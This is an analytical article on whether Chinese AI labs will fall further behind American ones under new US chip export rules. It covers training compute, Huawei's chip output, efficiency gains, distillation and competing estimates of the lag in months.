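V3's main training run took 2,664,000 chip hours, which would take 750 similar chips about five months. They would need 14 months for a run of Kimi K3's estimated size and about eight years for one of GPT-5's estimated size. A company can run experiments and serve customers from several small data centres, but splitting a final training run among them is much harder because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Unlike an ordinary chip shortage, the rule could therefore hurt final runs before other work.

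Moonshot is especially exposed because it trains on rented chips abroad. It cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). A Blackwell B300 cost $7.19 an hour to rent in November, so $150 million would rent about 2,400 of them for a year, seven times the new limit for B200s.

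The company has since tried harder to rent capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, according to a Reuters story cited in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Z.ai depends less on foreign data centres. It has switched on part of its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips.

### How many chips China can make

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and the Shanghai company SMIC manufactures them. Export restrictions prevent SMIC from buying the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. It can make advanced chips with older machines, but this takes more steps and spoils more chips. Nvidia sells millions of AI chips a year, while Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 that year.

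Memory is the other bottleneck. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of it, and the US government restricted its sale to China in December 2024. Huawei announced in September 2025 that its next chips would use memory of its own design, but it still has to get enough of that memory made.

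Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's chips would provide 5% as much total computing power as Nvidia's that year, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. He expected Huawei's output to grow, but Nvidia's to grow faster. McGuire wants to keep the export controls. His forecast for 2027 could easily be wrong if SMIC's factories improve.

Installed computing power is less lopsided. In a 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found about 75% of the capacity in the United States and 15% in China. The survey covered only a minority of the world's AI computers, and Chinese owners have reasons to hide theirs. It also counted machines by location, so a chip Alibaba rented in Malaysia would not have added to China's share.

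The ratio between individual companies can be much larger than the five-to-one ratio between the countries, because China's chips are spread across many developers, while a few American companies hold much of the US supply.

### Doing more with less

Moonshot claims that Kimi K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as K2. If so, the company could reach the same result with 40% of the computing power a year after K2. That gain is not unusual, and if American companies improved at the fourfold yearly rate that Dario Amodei estimated in 2025, it would not have reduced their advantage.

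A better argument for Chinese efficiency is that Kimi K3, released 11 months after GPT-5, beat it by about 7 points on Epoch AI's index with perhaps a seventh of the training compute. But American companies can also reduce the compute needed for old capabilities. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored about the same as R1 and used only slightly more compute.

*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that analysts attributed China's progress partly to efficiency and distillation. According to 金融界's *彭博：DeepSeek新模型发力，中美顶尖AI跑分差距缩至3%* (2026), Bloomberg also credited Chinese researchers' skill at adapting models to Chinese hardware and wrote that their progress raised doubts about the export controls.

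Meituan's LongCat 2.0 is the best example of what that hardware can do. Gul writes that Meituan trained it entirely on Chinese chips. Its popularity on OpenRouter shows that a Chinese company can train a competitive model without Nvidia, but not that China has enough chips to train many such models, or one at the frontier.

A smaller model is not necessarily cheaper to use. Z.ai says GLM-5.4's new design lets it match models with two to three trillion parameters, though it has only 750 billion. It scored close to Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, if both scores come from the same version of it. But GLM-5.4 cost about five times as much per task as GPT-6.2 Sol.

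### Why less computing might mean a growing lag

The argument that China will fall further behind needs four premises:

1. More computing power produces better models.
2. The American advantage in computing power is growing.
3. Chinese companies do not improve their efficiency faster than American ones.
4. Copying and learning from American models cannot make up the difference.

The growing advantage is essential, because a constant one would produce only a constant lag. Suppose that the computing power behind the best model, adjusted for efficiency, grows tenfold a year. A company with a tenth as much then reaches each level 12 months late, every year:

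lag in months = 12 × log₁₀(American computing power / Chinese computing power)

If the ratio doubles from 10 to 20, the lag grows to almost 16 months. McGuire's forecast for Huawei and the November rule both support a growing ratio. Smuggling, legal sales of the H200 and better Chinese factories would all limit its growth.

By the same formula, a lag of five months corresponds to a ratio of only 2.6, far below even the cautious estimates for training runs, which suggests that other things have helped China. Chinese companies may be more efficient, gain a lot from following others, or need less computing than this simple model assumes.

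An AI developer needs fewer resources to follow than to lead. An American release proves that a goal is achievable, so a follower can skip many failed experiments. It can also learn some of the methods from published research and get training data through distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models".

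This advantage shrinks as a company nears the frontier and has less left to copy, so it can keep a lag short without ever closing it. It also depends on access that Washington and the American companies are trying to cut off. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States, which includes smuggled chips and distillation. Today's lag reflects both parts and could be much longer without the second.

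### Did the lag grow?

Zvi predicted in June 2025 that DeepSeek would have increasing trouble with its shortage of computing power. Consistent with his prediction, the lag on Epoch AI's index grew for about half a year, until Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026.

The lag then shrank again with Kimi K3, and CAISI's estimates of it also fell between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. In July, Zvi himself wrote that the best estimate of the gap was at its lowest point. That month Anthropic, which was asking for tighter export controls, said Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

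The evidence from R1 to Kimi K3 is mixed. The lag in time grew on Epoch AI's index but shrank by Zvi's estimates. The forecast fits better when the gap is measured in capability, since Kimi K3 was about 2 index points further behind the best American model than R1 had been. Zvi makes the same point when he writes that "the months are denser now".

American models had pulled ahead on the Artificial Analysis index by early December 2026, but the new chip rule can hardly explain why. It had been in force for less than three weeks, and the models in the ranking had finished most or all of their training before it took effect. Earlier chip shortages, the timing of model releases and the revision of the index may have contributed.

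### Where the estimate of nine months came from

Ahmed warned of a lag of up to nine months and listed export controls among the causes. The News International traces the figure to researchers at DeepSeek, who estimated internally in October that their lag, then roughly three to six months, could grow to nine if they lost all access to distillation. The newspaper does not name its source for this.

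DeepSeek's researchers made the estimate the month before the government published the chip rule, and they were considering a complete end to distillation, which had not happened. The estimate is therefore not a forecast of the rule's effects. Their starting point was also favourable to DeepSeek. CAISI had put V4 Pro eight months behind, and adding the same three to six months would give a gap of 11 to 14 months.

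The chip rule would reportedly delay new models. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its computing power abroad. This example assumes that each Moonshot flagship is five months behind on release day and that no other Chinese company does better before the next one. With a release every six months, China's lag would average eight months and reach 11 just before the next model. With a release every year, it would average 11 months and reach 17. Other Chinese companies would probably shorten the lag by releasing better models in between, especially if they could train on Chinese chips.
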